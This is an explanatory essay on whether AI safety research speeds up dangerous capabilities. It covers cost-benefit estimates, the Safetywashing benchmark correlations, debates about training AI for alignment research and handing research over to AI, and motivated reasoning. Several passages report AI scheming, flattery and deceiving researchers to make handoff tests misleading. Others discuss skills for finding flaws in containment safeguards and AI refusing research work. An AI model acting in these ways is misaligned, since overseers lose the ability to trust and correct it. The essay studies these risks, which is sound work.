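In a month of work, safety researchers advance safety research by one month and capabilities by *A* × *B* months. The harm as a fraction of the benefit is therefore *A* × *B* × *C*, or between 1% and 10%. Christiano's figure was nearer 1%. He thought capabilities research makes up less than 30% of what brings advanced AI closer, and the rest comes from things like better chips and experience with products.

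Christiano expected most disagreement to be about *B*. His impression was that many people in the safety community would put it at 100%, or even, counting only good alignment work, at ten times what the same researchers could do by working on capabilities directly. The harm would be 10% to 100% of the benefit in the first case and one to ten times the benefit in the second. He agreed that acceleration would then be a major consideration in choosing a project.

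His estimate is an average, which may obscure a few very harmful projects. If one project in a hundred caused all the acceleration, an average harm of 1% would mean that this project does as much harm as a typical project does good. Habryka and Ngo think RLHF was an unusually harmful case, and an estimate for the whole field cannot show that they are wrong. The estimate is more useful to a researcher with no particular reason to think a project is unusual.

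Christiano also suspected that many people who complain about acceleration actually doubt that the research makes AI safer, and he thought they should argue that directly. If they are right, *q* × *b* is close to zero and the project is a waste of time even if it accelerates nothing.

### Would somebody else have done it soon?

The simplest estimate of *d* is how long another team would have taken to make the same discovery. Conjecture thinks this kind of reasoning makes early advances look less harmful than they are, because AI progress may grow exponentially for a time. Its post includes a graph in which a small early gain leads to catastrophe much sooner.

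Shah replied that the supposedly small gain in the graph was worth a third to a half of all the time remaining. He also pointed out that exponential growth does not have the effect Conjecture described. If capability *C* grows in proportion to itself, then

d*C*/d*t* = *kC*

where *k* is the growth rate. A discovery that multiplies capability by 1 + *s* brings every later level forward by ln(1 + *s*)/*k*, whenever it happens. If capability doubles every year, for instance, a single gain of 5% saves about 26 days. That is exactly how long everyone else would have taken to make the same gain, so compounding adds nothing to the simple estimate.

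Conjecture answered that the graph was only an illustration. It gave the example of a discovery that attracts $2 billion of extra investment, which then grows at 20% a year for ten years. That investment would reach about $12 billion, but its share of all AI investment would stay the same if the rest grew at the same rate. Another participant noted that early gains could matter more if progress were faster than exponential, which might happen if each advance also raised the growth rate. That is possible, but neither the graph nor the investment example supports it.

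Conjecture has a better argument about what happens when many people reason in the same way, as Christiano's colleagues could have done about RLHF. If ten teams could each make a discovery, an estimate of one team's effect may be correct. But a community deciding what its members should do has to estimate how long the discovery would take if all ten held back.

### How far do the results spread?

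Publishing a result can speed up everyone, not only the team that found it. The two sides disagreed about a real example, chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a language model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Conjecture says a small group around AI Dungeon, a text game that runs on language models, knew of the technique for a few years before it became widely known. Companies then began training models to reason this way, and Conjecture believes the delay had slowed progress drastically.

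Christiano doubted nearly all of this. He thought the technique became popular when models became good enough to benefit from it, around the time of Google's PaLM, and that anybody who wanted a model to solve mathematics problems would have tried it. He thought the delay had almost no effect on when advanced AI would arrive, and that any effect came through investment. Conjecture replied that several sources supported its account of the technique's history, and that impressive results attract money and attention. Both agreed that the technique could matter through investment, but neither had a measurement of that effect.

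Publishing usually raises both *b* and *d*, since it helps other alignment researchers too. A team can therefore apply the inequality twice, first to doing the research privately and then, once it has results, to publishing them.

### What would the researcher do instead?

A project can pass the test and still be worse than something else the same team could do. In the invented example, the version that speeds up AI by 0.3 of a day has a benefit of 0.01 point and a harm of 0.005, for a net gain of 0.005. If the team could instead do a project with a benefit of 0.006 and no acceleration, it should choose that project.

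A safer alternative project will often be less useful for alignment. 307th argues that working out how to build an aligned general intelligence requires knowing how to build a general intelligence, so promising alignment research will tend to have implications for capabilities. A researcher who avoids every such topic may avoid the best ones. Christiano similarly argues that if safety researchers across the field gave up 30% of their possible topics, they would crowd into the rest, where each additional person adds less. He guesses that this would be at least two to four times worse than doing a little less of everything.

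### Measuring gains in capability

Dan Hendrycks, who leads the Center for AI Safety, thinks researchers rely too much on arguments of this kind when they could test a new method by measuring a model's general abilities and its safety before and after applying it. A method passes the test if it makes the model better at resisting attacks but no better at anything else, and it has a capabilities externality if it improves both safety and general abilities.

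The test depends on safety scores measuring something other than general ability. Hendrycks, Richard Ren and colleagues examined this in *Safetywashing*. They collected the results of dozens of language models on 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then gave each model a capability score, a weighted sum of its results, with weights chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. For the 26 models trained to chat or follow instructions, this score captured about 71% of the variation.

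They then compared each model's rank on this score with its rank on various safety tests. A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings are identical, and −100% means that they are reversed. The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so a safety test with a similar figure adds little information beyond what a capability test provides. Ren and colleagues regarded anything below 40% as low. The table gives some of their results for chat models, with every test scored so that a higher result means a safer model.

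| Test | What it rewards | Correlation with capability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts | 88.8 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7 |
| RMS calibration error | Confidence that matches accuracy | 20.1 |
| GCG | Resisting computer-generated attacks | −28.4 |
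| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5 |

Around half the safety tests were closely tied to capability. Two of these, QuALITY and the science test GPQA, are common in research on scalable oversight. More capable models did worse on tests of sycophancy and dangerous knowledge.

Small differences in how researchers measure a property can matter a great deal. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for the calibration error in the table. For a model that is right with probability *p* when it states confidence *c*, the Brier score (where lower is better) averages

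(*p* − *c*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The first part measures calibration, but the second falls as an accurate model becomes more accurate. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.24. Another is right 95% of the time and always reports 90% confidence. Its calibration is worse, but its score is 0.05. A researcher using the Brier score to compare the two would mistake the second model's greater accuracy for better calibration.

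*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of the same study, advises researchers to work on problems that larger models will not solve by themselves. By this reasoning, a project's benefit, like its harm, depends on what others would have done without it. If the next generation of models will fix a fault anyway, *b* is small.

These correlations come from comparing different models, so they do not show the effect of any one method. More capable models score higher on TruthfulQA, but a method that raises the TruthfulQA score need not make a model more capable. Hendrycks's test, which keeps the model the same and changes the method, is better suited to judging a single project. Ren and colleagues considered requiring this kind of test in all safety research but thought such norms tend to weaken over time. Researchers in one branch of image recognition, for example, had used measures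 that controlled for general ability, but later work moved away from them. Ren and colleagues left out interpretability, which has no well-established tests.

Later studies found a weaker connection between safety and capability for models acting as agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured how inclined models were to use dangerous capabilities, and reported a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general quality. It measured quality by the LMArena ranking, which is based on people's votes for the answers they prefer. *Safetywashing* had treated an earlier version of that ranking as a test of alignment, so researchers disagree about whether human preference should count as a measure of safety or of capability.

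*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) audited several safety tests for agents. The correlation between capability and scores for misaligned behaviour was −0.45 among the first 21 models, 0.07 among 19 newer ones, and −0.16 for all 40 together. The uncertainty range for the last figure included the original −0.45, so the apparent change may be due to chance. Models from different companies also differed in safety even when their capability scores were similar. This suggests that a company's training choices affect safety, and that safety scores for agents measure more than capability.

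Even a perfect test of general ability would miss some kinds of acceleration. InstructGPT was a much better product than GPT-3, but at first it did worse on several standard tests, so a team checking only those tests could have concluded that RLHF had no capabilities externality. Christiano made this objection to Hendrycks, arguing that unreliable behaviour keeps companies from using AI in many applications, so research that makes models more robust or honest also makes them more valuable. Hendrycks replied that commercial value and general capability are different. He granted that safer systems are more likely to be used, which could hasten the danger, but he thought this effect was very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly. His test can detect a gain in the model's abilities, but estimating *d* also requires a judgement about what customers and investors will do.

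### Does faster progress now mean slower progress later?

The overhang argument is about the other side of the inequality, the harm done by each day of acceleration. If people neglect some easy way to improve AI, they may discover it all at once when the stakes are higher. Christiano has compared these neglected improvements to "dry tinder". For example, in a passage that Ngo quotes, he says he would rather a transformative AI system cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because slower growth in spending now would leave room for faster growth later.

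Christiano put rough numbers on the argument in his replies to Conjecture. He thought it plausible that making AI look a year more advanced today would bring the arrival of dangerous AI forward by only half a year, since building chips and training people would still take time. The world would lose a year now and get half a year back later. He also thought that time close to that arrival was worth much more, because researchers could study the risks directly and governments would be paying attention. If a later year is worth twice as much as an earlier one, the loss and the gain cancel out.

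He guessed that faster progress had been helpful until about the time of GPT-3 and harmful since, though less harmful than people assume. Conjecture put the turning point at about GPT-2, so by 2023 both thought further acceleration did more harm than good.

In the invented example, this adjustment changes the answer. The project brought AI forward by one day, a loss of 0.017 point. If half a day comes back later and is worth the same as any other half-day, the loss falls to about 0.008 and the project passes. If that later half-day is worth twice as much, the loss disappears. A team that wants to go ahead can therefore make its project pass by assuming an overhang.

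Ngo thinks this is roughly what happened. People who fear a development can justify hastening it by arguing that others will then have less left to do, reasoning he calls "extremely slippery". In his account, people chose the part of AI progress they wanted to speed up and assumed that something else would limit progress later, while others used the same argument to speed up that something else. Christiano applied the argument to investment and to public understanding of what AI can do, as well as to technical work. Ngo calls the result a "bottleneck of the gaps", in which the limiting factor is always whatever safety researchers have not yet found a reason to accelerate.

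The supply of chips was the most plausible remaining limit. Ngo thinks AI progress has weakened this limit too, by attracting enormous amounts of capital. He cites a figure attributing 39% of the growth in US output in the first nine months of 2025 to AI investment. He also notes that several safety researchers, including Christiano, now take seriously the possibility that AI will improve its own software very rapidly without needing more chips. If they are right, using up the spare computing power early would have brought that rapid improvement closer. Ngo himself does not expect it to happen, but he thinks people who do can no longer rely on the old overhang argument.

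His objection shows that the argument is easy to misuse, not that overhangs never exist. One participant in the Conjecture discussion gave two conditions for closing an overhang to be clearly good: other people must be almost certain to close it anyway, and closing it early must not lead to further discoveries or investment. Chain-of-thought prompting may meet the first condition, since it was easy to find, but it is much less likely to meet the second. But if an overhang is the only thing keeping dangerous AI from arriving, closing it would be disastrous.

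A commenter from AI Impacts described an unpublished look at whether progress in AI and other technologies slowed after sudden advances. If a steady underlying trend governed progress, a large jump should be followed by a slower period. Large advances appeared to have no effect on the later rate of progress, so the time gained did not seem to be lost later. The commenter's best guess was still that Christiano was right. The dataset was small, nobody had done rigorous statistics on it, and most of the technologies were still improving exponentially, so the result may not hold for a field that is running out of easy improvements.

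## Should researchers train AI to be better at alignment research?

Alignment work made InstructGPT more useful as a side effect. Some researchers now propose deliberately improving AI skills that alignment research needs and that AI companies may neglect. They expect AI systems to do most alignment research soon, and want those systems to be good at it before AI becomes too dangerous to control. Critics fear that the same skills will speed up AI development. In 2026 the two sides debated this publicly, and each conceded some of the other's points.

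### Handing safety research over to AI

The most ambitious plan is handoff, which means leaving safety research largely to AI systems. Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny examine it in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026). In the full version, AI would do nearly all the work of building its own successors, deal with dangers from other AI projects and make the strategic decisions, while people kept the power to correct it or shut it down. Greenblatt and Stastny think this would be hugely risky and that gaining more time for safety work would be much better. If that isn't possible, they think handoff is probably the best option left.

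They would hand the job over to an AI only slightly more capable than the job requires. More capable systems are harder to check and contain, and in their view more likely to scheme, which means pretending to share their developers' goals while pursuing others. Waiting for a more capable system would also save little time, since an AI that only matched the best human experts in ability might already work more than 30 times as fast.

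But an AI at that level might be excellent at programming and poor at judgement. Its developers would then have to wait for a stronger and more dangerous model before they could hand over any work. Greenblatt and Stastny therefore want to improve the skills most likely to lag behind, such as messy conceptual research, anticipating safety problems, and making strategic decisions with little feedback.

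In an invented example, AI will become hard to control in 24 months and able to take over safety research in 30. Special training would make it able to take over safety research in 20 months, but also hard to control in 23. The danger would arrive a month sooner, but AI could work on safety for three months beforehand instead of starting six months too late. Greenblatt and Stastny accept that some general acceleration of AI progress may be unavoidable. They are much more reluctant to make AI more useful for all kinds of work, which they say would clearly speed up progress if it worked.

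In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, Wei Dai, who has long written about the philosophical problems of advanced AI, suggests that an AI with good strategic judgement might realise that letting AI rapidly improve itself is too dangerous, and might help people arrange a pause. He prefers this to AI systems deciding on their own to refuse to do AI research, because companies would treat refusal as a fault and train it away. Dai had previously hoped to improve AI's philosophical ability, but he thinks strategic ability may be easier to improve, since people have a clearer idea of what good strategy is and it builds on simpler kinds of planning that are easier to train.

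Dai warns that the plan could backfire if the AI is not already aligned, since being better at strategy would help it take over. One reader argued that plenty of people already understand that building superintelligence now is a bad idea, but lack the ability to coordinate everyone else. An AI that reached the same conclusion would not solve that problem unless it had more influence than they do.

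### Why judgement may hold back safety research

Companies train AI most effectively on tasks with plenty of examples and reliable feedback. A program can run code or check a proof, but nobody can test several strategies for surviving superintelligence and keep the one that works. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "conceptual reasoning" for work on questions where evidence is scarce, nobody can verify the answer in practice, and people have to rely on argument. It cites a 2026 report in which METR found AI agents exceptionally strong on problems where progress is easy to check, but significantly worse than human experts in judgement.

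Poor judgement is likely to hold back safety research more than AI development, mainly because mistakes in development are easier to correct. A company that pursues the wrong line of research will eventually notice from its test results or sales, and can try something else. But researchers who wrongly judge a powerful system to be safe might not get a second attempt. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) likewise argues that AI is rapidly automating the technical execution of alignment research, and that the main obstacle is now turning vague concerns into precise questions and deciding which ones matter.

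Caspar Oesterheld, who works on this at Redwood Research, gives his reasons in *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)*, a MATS notice for applicants to a research training programme. He grants that many useful skills, such as coding, also create AI risk and that companies already work on them. He wants to improve the skills that ordinary training will neglect or even damage. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research* describes one way this damage could occur. Training on problems with checkable answers usually gives a model the same score for declining to answer as for answering wrongly, so the model never learns to admit uncertainty.

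Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues combined three tests into an index so that researchers can tell whether a model's conceptual reasoning has improved. A score of 0 corresponds to random guessing.

| Test | What it measures | Weight in the index | Estimated highest achievable score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | Whether a model rates arguments as experts do | 60% | 85 |
| ACCoRD | Whether its stated probabilities and preferences are consistent | 20% | 100 |
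| DTBench | Whether it can reason about decisions that involve predictions of its own behaviour or near copies of itself | 20% | about 100 |

The ceiling for LMCA is below 100 because the experts' ratings are noisy. With these weights, the ceiling for the whole index is about 91. The best model in August 2026, Anthropic's Opus 5, scored 73.6.

A high LMCA score partly means agreeing with Emery Cooper, who rated nearly all of the 1,461 arguments. Cooper and colleagues had other people rate some of them too. These raters agreed with one another much better than models agreed with them, and they spent seven or eight hours discussing their ratings of about 50 arguments. The ratings therefore reflect more than one person's taste, but a small group of like-minded researchers could still share a mistake. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that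 philosophy, especially ethics, may be harder to evaluate than other conceptual research, partly because the right answers may depend on a human point of view.

The results give some support to both sides. Scores have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expect LMCA to start reaching its limit in about a year. So companies' ordinary training is already improving conceptual reasoning, though perhaps not soon enough. But Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash led their companies' models on many other tests and not on this index, which suggests that the index measures something besides general ability. Most of the dispute is about whether researchers can improve that other ability without also improving general ability, which these results don't show.

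### The case against

A critic of training AI for alignment research argued in 2026 that much the same weaknesses in current AI systems hold back both alignment research and AI development. These systems reason badly about messy questions and are unreliable when nobody can check the answer. An AI that overcame these weaknesses might be better at philosophy, but also at inventing network designs or finding a way for models to keep learning after training. Even if a team improved only one narrow skill, a company could copy the method and apply it to other skills.

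The critic granted that philosophy is probably more useful for alignment than for automating AI research, but doubted whether anyone can train a model to be good at philosophy without making it good at messy thinking in general.

A second argument is about work that takes calendar time. People who want a pause in AI development have to persuade legislators, and people who want a treaty need technology for verifying how much computing power each country uses. Better AI may do little to shorten such work. If AI can do a fraction *p* of a task *s* times as fast as people, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole task speeds up by a factor of

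1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

Suppose AI works 20 times as fast as people and can do 90% of AI development but only 30% of the work on a treaty. AI development would then go about seven times as fast, but work on the treaty only 1.4 times as fast. One reader objected that better AI also means more safety research gets done before it is too late. The critic agreed that AI labour could make up much of the lost time, but not for people trying to get bills through Congress, who would gain little from AI six months more advanced than today's.

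The critic also thought that trust was a bigger obstacle to handoff than skill. Today's models can flatter users, behave dishonestly and depart from the principles their developers wrote for them, and more intensive training may make this worse. Researchers have no good way to check a model's alignment research, so they can't rely on it unless they trust the model, however skilled it is. Models will probably become more skilled at this research anyway as their general ability grows. So someone who favours handoff could do at least as much good by working on alignment directly, for instance by investigating why models behave differently when they notice they are being tested.

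Greenblatt and Stastny do not really answer this. They agree that avoiding scheming is a large part of the difficulty, but mostly assume others will deal with it separately. Their proposals for improving judgement address the other things a handoff would need.

In their last main argument, the critic questioned whether supporters of these projects were being consistent. Supporters sometimes say that conceptual reasoning is neglected and easy to improve. But when asked about side effects, they say that companies have already spent billions on AI and made all the easy improvements, so a small safety team could hardly add anything. The critic found it hard to believe both claims while also believing that conceptual reasoning overlaps with the skills companies have been improving. If the skills overlap and conceptual reasoning is easy to improve, then companies must have missed some easy improvements.

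The critic concluded that such projects take an unnecessary risk when other work looks equally promising, but was not confident that they do more harm than good.

### The reply

A researcher who works on conceptual reasoning replied that many of these points were partly right: acceleration is bad, the side effects are not zero, and misalignment could prevent some uses of a more skilful AI. But the researcher argued that most alignment research has side effects, so it isn't enough to list them or mention other projects, and that the critic had not compared the size of the harm with the size of the benefit.

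The defender's main argument about the size of the effect was that companies already try as hard as they can to make AI good at AI research, so a small team working on philosophy would add almost nothing to that effort but could add a lot where nobody else is working. Capabilities researchers had often told the defender that a proposed philosophy dataset was too remote from ordinary uses to help their models much. In their experience, training on one kind of task usually does little to improve performance on others unless the training is very large and varied.

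This reasoning can also count against the project. If companies' general training already makes AI better at philosophy along with everything else, a specialist team may have little left to do. The defender acknowledged this possibility.

To answer the charge of inconsistency, the defender imagined being one of the few living speakers of Ainu, an indigenous language of Japan, and wanting AI to speak it well. Such a person could surely make a model much better at debating ethics in Ainu. That skill overlaps heavily with debating ethics in English, but nobody would conclude that the same person could make the model much better at debating ethics in English. A skill can therefore be easy to improve even if it overlaps with one that is hard to improve, because the easy gains may lie entirely in the part the two skills don't share.

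The analogy answers the charge of inconsistency, but it does not show that philosophy resembles Ainu in the relevant way. A model that speaks poor Ainu lacks vocabulary and grammar that are of no use in English, whereas a model that argues poorly about philosophy may lack an ability it would also need in AI research, such as noticing a weak assumption.

The defender had more direct evidence from the project's work on decision theory, where researchers sometimes saw older versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet choose an action on the grounds that 0 is greater than 1. The defender could not remember those models making such mistakes about mathematics elsewhere. The models evidently knew the arithmetic but failed to apply it to an unfamiliar subject. A few examples might correct this without making them better at mathematics. This is only an anecdote, but it illustrates how a weakness in philosophy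 could be limited to that subject. Moral philosophy may be another case, since skill in judging what one ought to do may not help much in predicting experimental results.

They also disagreed about whether a better AI would help people who want a pause. The critic expected companies to have the best systems and use them to argue for their own position. The defender suggested training AI to assess whether a pause is needed, which would help whichever side was right. The defender agreed that training it simply to lobby was more doubtful.

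On trust, the defender pointed out that today's models are aligned well enough for added skill to be useful. Opus 5.5 helps much more with alignment experiments than Opus 4.1 did, and much of the improvement came from ordinary capabilities work. This is a good argument for AI assistants whose work people still review, but a weaker one for handoff, where people would no longer review most of the work.

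The defender thought the critic had missed a more serious danger. Some skills, such as finding flaws in the safeguards meant to contain AI, would help an AI to take power but are far from anything companies are trying to train. Since nobody else is working to improve these skills, a small team could accidentally improve them a lot. This follows from the same argument that suggests the effect on AI research is small.

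### The "step by step" example

Both sides discussed chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to think step by step. At first this was only elicitation, or getting a model to use abilities it already has. Someone who just wanted clearer answers to philosophical questions could have come up with it. Companies later created the reasoning models that came after ChatGPT by training models to produce much longer reasoning on problems with checkable answers. Tillman (2026) judges that this change has likely sped up general progress in AI. The critic concluded that a modest technique can rest on a mechanism far more general than its inventors realise.

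The defender replied that people in the field regard such cases as exceptions, but acknowledged others, such as training models to follow instructions. Another participant doubted that one striking success is much evidence of whether work on philosophy will have a similar result. Techniques that improve everything become famous, while few people remember the prompts that improved only one kind of answer. The example shows that the danger is real, but not how common it is. It also matters whether, as Christiano argued, others would have found this technique anyway.

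Methods carry more risk than data here because they are easier to reuse. Telling a model to think step by step works on almost any subject, so anyone who learned of the technique could use it for AI research. A collection of rated arguments about decision theory is much harder to reuse for anything else. The defender agreed that techniques spread by default, and preferred to make datasets and tests, or to do the laborious work of adapting existing methods to philosophy. The defender thought new general techniques were less worthwhile, partly because other researchers would soon find them.

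This is a good defence of datasets, but the project does more than collect data. MATS lists testing training ideas among the main tasks for people who join Oesterheld's team. In an earlier funding update, Nguyen, a co-author of the index, said the project aimed to measure conceptual reasoning and improve it through elicitation, and that the team was close to a model that could write good critiques of arguments. The critic's worry applies most directly to this work on improving models. A method that makes a model better at criticising philosophy might also make it better at criticising plans for experiments, which AI companies would obviously find useful.

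### Using each generation of AI to secure the next

An AI does not need to be perfectly aligned or wise before people hand safety research over to it. Greenblatt and Stastny hope that a good enough system would improve its own alignment and judgement, then build an even better successor. They call the range of starting points from which this works a "Basin of Good Deference". Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* describes a similar plan for philosophy, in which human philosophers judge the first AI systems, the best of those judge the next generation, and so on. With either plan, people would need to know whether each generation was really better than the last.

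A simple invented model shows why it could be hard to tell whether AI's faults are shrinking or growing from one generation to the next. Suppose each generation passes on its faults to the next, multiplied by a number *k*. After ten generations, a fault would shrink to about 11% of its original size if *k* is 0.8, but grow to about six times that size if *k* is 1.2. The two cases differ much less after one generation, and people have to tell them apart while relying more and more on AI to measure the faults. A flaw in the AI's judgement could also make it worse at noticing that flaw in its successor.

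Greenblatt and Stastny recognise much of this. They are fairly confident that something like the basin exists but unsure how easy it is to reach, and they say that even the AI systems in charge might not know how much effort to spend on their own alignment. They guess that, given a good start, the plan would have a better than 90% chance of success with about a month's lead over outside dangers, but the good start is the part most in doubt.

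Their answer is to test the AI before handing over. If it will later work alone for five months at 50 times human speed, a one-month trial would cover about four years of human work. Running the trial is feasible, but people might need many months or even years to judge the result when it consists of difficult arguments. Greenblatt and Stastny suggest some partial solutions. Researchers could ask the AI to reproduce findings that MIRI has never published, which therefore can't be in its training data. They could also weaken the supervision used in training, measure how much the AI's behaviour deteriorates, and extrapolate to tasks that nobody can supervise. A steep decline would be a warning against handing over such tasks. The extrapolation would still have to hold for systems and tasks unlike any that the researchers had tested, and the AI could make all these tests misleading by deliberately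 deceiving the researchers.

### What evidence would settle the dispute?

The critic said their position rests on the belief that improving one narrow skill in a language model generally depends on some mechanism that would improve other skills too. Clear counterexamples would change the critic's mind. Teaching a model a rare language might be one, but both sides care more about reasoning skills.

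To look for a counterexample, a team could train one copy of a model on expert-rated philosophical arguments and another on the same amount of unrelated material, then test both on conceptual reasoning and AI research tasks. If the philosophical training produced a large gain in conceptual reasoning and almost none in AI research, that would support the defender, while similar gains in both would support the critic. The blogger weyxie, in *Define, measure, and improve reasoning qualities*, proposes adding tests of harmful qualities, so that researchers could see whether a model that becomes more consistent about probabilities also becomes more deceptive. Such tests would address Dai's warning, as well as the defender's worry about skills that help AI take power.

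Another test needs no new training. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research* suggests comparing versions of one model saved at different stages of its development. If an earlier version does better at open-ended questions and worse at mathematics, the two abilities are at least partly separable, and companies could offer safety researchers the earlier version. The paper adds that apparently nobody has built such a comparison yet.

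Neither experiment would settle whether a skilful AI can be trusted with safety research, or how much harm losing a month would do. They would mainly improve the estimate of how many days sooner a project would bring dangerous AI, which is only one of the guesses needed to estimate the project's effects. Finding that a dataset was safe also would not show that a new training method was equally safe. Someone would have to test the method on AI research, and if it worked, they would have discovered a capabilities technique and would have to decide whether to publish it.

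## How does wanting a conclusion change the way people judge evidence?

Most estimates in these disputes come from people who already favour or oppose the project in question. Even when these people are honest, motivated reasoning can skew their answers. This is a mostly unconscious bias towards conclusions one wants to be true, and it is one cause of confirmation bias, the wider tendency to favour what one already believes. The two biases usually favour the same conclusion, since people tend to like their own beliefs, but they can differ, as when a patient expects bad news from a medical test while hoping for good news.

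### Reasoning towards a preferred answer

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda distinguished between wanting to be accurate and wanting a particular answer. People who want a particular answer search their memories for facts and rules that support it, and sometimes combine these into new theories. Someone who hopes to do well at university may recall past successes more readily than failures, then think of reasons their personality suits academic work. The conclusion feels objective because they don't notice that a different hope would have brought different memories to mind.

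Kunda also argued that, to believe what they want, people need a justification they think would persuade a neutral observer. If they can't construct one, they often accept the unwelcome conclusion. So wishes should influence people most when the evidence is thin enough to support several answers. Trying to be accurate helps only if people know a better way to reason. In several experiments that Kunda reviewed, participants stayed biased even when researchers paid or urged them to be accurate.

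Epley and Gilovich (2016), in *The Mechanics of Motivated Reasoning*, argue that preferences affect how people gather evidence, process arguments and recall the past. They explain that accuracy competes with other goals, such as status or agreement with one's peers (quoted in Conversable Economist, *What Are Motivated Beliefs*, 2016). Someone trying to persuade an audience focuses on why their own arguments are right, and may become more convincing but less accurate as a result.

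A mock-trial experiment described in the same article shows that assigning people a role can create a preference for one conclusion. Participants read about a trial and judged whether the accused was guilty. Some knew before reading that they would play the prosecutor or the defence lawyer, while others learned their role only after giving a judgement. Those who knew they would prosecute were more likely to think the evidence showed guilt, and those who knew they would defend were more likely to think the opposite. The researchers assigned the roles, so the participants' earlier beliefs are unlikely to explain the difference.

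What people want to believe also affects when they stop looking for evidence. According to Dawson, Gilovich and Regan's *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task* (2002), people considering a welcome claim in effect ask "Can I believe this?" and can stop once they find some support. When the claim is unwelcome, they ask "Must I believe this?" and keep looking for a flaw.

Researchers tested this with a well-known logic puzzle. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. People must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule. Only E and 7 can prove it wrong, but many people turn over the 4, which can't, and overlook the 7. Typically, only about 20% of people solve the puzzle.

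In Dawson and colleagues' version, 44 students answered questions about how strongly they felt emotions and learned whether they scored high or low. They then tested an invented rule that everyone with high scores, or everyone with low scores, had died early. Each card stood for a person, and the students chose two to turn over. Among students whose own score the rule linked to early death, 46% chose correctly, compared with 10% of the rest. Choosing two cards at random would succeed 17% of the time, so the rest did no better than guessing. The groups were small, with only 11 correct answers in one and 2 in the other, though a second study using an unpleasant stereotype gave a similar result. In these studies, wanting to reject a claim improved people's reasoning, but they did not take the same care with claims they had no wish to reject.

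Wanting to feel fair can also mislead people. In another experiment that Conversable Economist describes, participants divided an appealing task and a dull one between themselves and someone else, and could toss a coin to decide. About half tossed it. Ninety per cent of them ended up with the appealing task, far more than a fair coin would produce, yet they rated their conduct as more moral than those who hadn't tossed the coin rated theirs.

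In *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, the blogger Scott Alexander speculates that motivated reasoning arises because people learn to avoid behaviour that turned out badly. Deciding where to look is a kind of behaviour, so unpleasant results can discourage it. Vision itself can't work like this, because someone who learned from fright to stop seeing lions would soon be eaten. But someone who dreads being behind on their taxes may learn not to open the accounts. Judging whether a political programme worked involves many such decisions about which sources to check and how much attention to give them.

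### How large is the bias?

Researchers typically study how people choose evidence by asking participants for an opinion or a decision, then offering them a list of articles for and against it. Hart and colleagues combined 91 such studies in 2009. *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation* describes the average result as equivalent to choosing 1.92 supporting items for every opposing one. Dolores Albarracín, one of Hart's co-authors, told the Illinois News Bureau it was good news that people would seek out the other side about one time in three.

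The preference for agreeing material was stronger when people were committed to their view or when the subject involved their values. It was weaker when they felt confident, perhaps because confident people have less to fear from an opposing article. It reversed in the few cases where the opposing material was more useful for the task, as it would be for someone preparing for a debate. Most participants were students, and half of the results date from 1981 or earlier, so the exact ratio may not hold for professionals studying their own subject.

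Reading both sides doesn't remove the bias, because it also affects how people judge what they read. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, ran two experiments in which 126 and 136 students rated arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action. The researchers told them to set their feelings aside and be objective, but the students still tended to accept arguments on their own side and think of objections to the others.

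Seth Herd, a former neuroscience researcher who has applied this literature to AI alignment, describes Taber and Lodge's study in more detail in *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*. Students with the strongest views and the most knowledge spent 25–50% longer on unwelcome arguments, or roughly four to seven extra seconds on each. When asked what they had been thinking, they reported mostly criticisms. They rarely looked for the best version of an opposing argument or for weaknesses in one they liked. Students with weaker views and less knowledge were more even-handed, but they still had around three times as many thoughts in favour of their own side as against it.

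The arguments for each side in this experiment differed in content, so some may have been better than others. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018), a meta-analysis of 51 experiments with 18,815 American participants, therefore left it out. It included only experiments in which both versions of the material were as alike as possible except for which side they favoured. In one from 1979, people with strong opinions on the death penalty read invented studies of whether it deters murder. The versions described the same methods with different results, but participants thought the research was better when it supported their opinion.

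Across the 51 experiments, the average correlation between whether material favoured a person's side and how well they rated it was 0.245. Herd estimates that this is roughly the difference between 3.5 and 4 on a seven-point scale. Liberals and conservatives were about equally biased. People were no less biased about scientific evidence than about other material, such as policy proposals. Results ranged from almost no bias to a correlation of 0.696. The average was 0.266 in published experiments but only 0.139 in unpublished ones, so 0.245 may be somewhat too high, although other checks gave no sign that disappointing results were missing.

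Herd argues that small biases become large when each affects the next step in someone's thinking. As an invented example, suppose the evidence is evenly balanced, but someone reads 1.92 favourable items for every unfavourable one, gives each favourable item 10% more weight, and remembers it 10% better. Favourable evidence will then have about 2.3 times as much influence (1.92 × 1.1 × 1.1). Most of this imbalance comes from the choice of reading, and reading both sides equally would reduce the ratio to about 1.2. No one has measured the whole process, and in some experiments people remembered unwelcome arguments just as well or better. But people's preferences can also affect the answer through how they frame a question and whom they consult.

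### Findings that did not hold up

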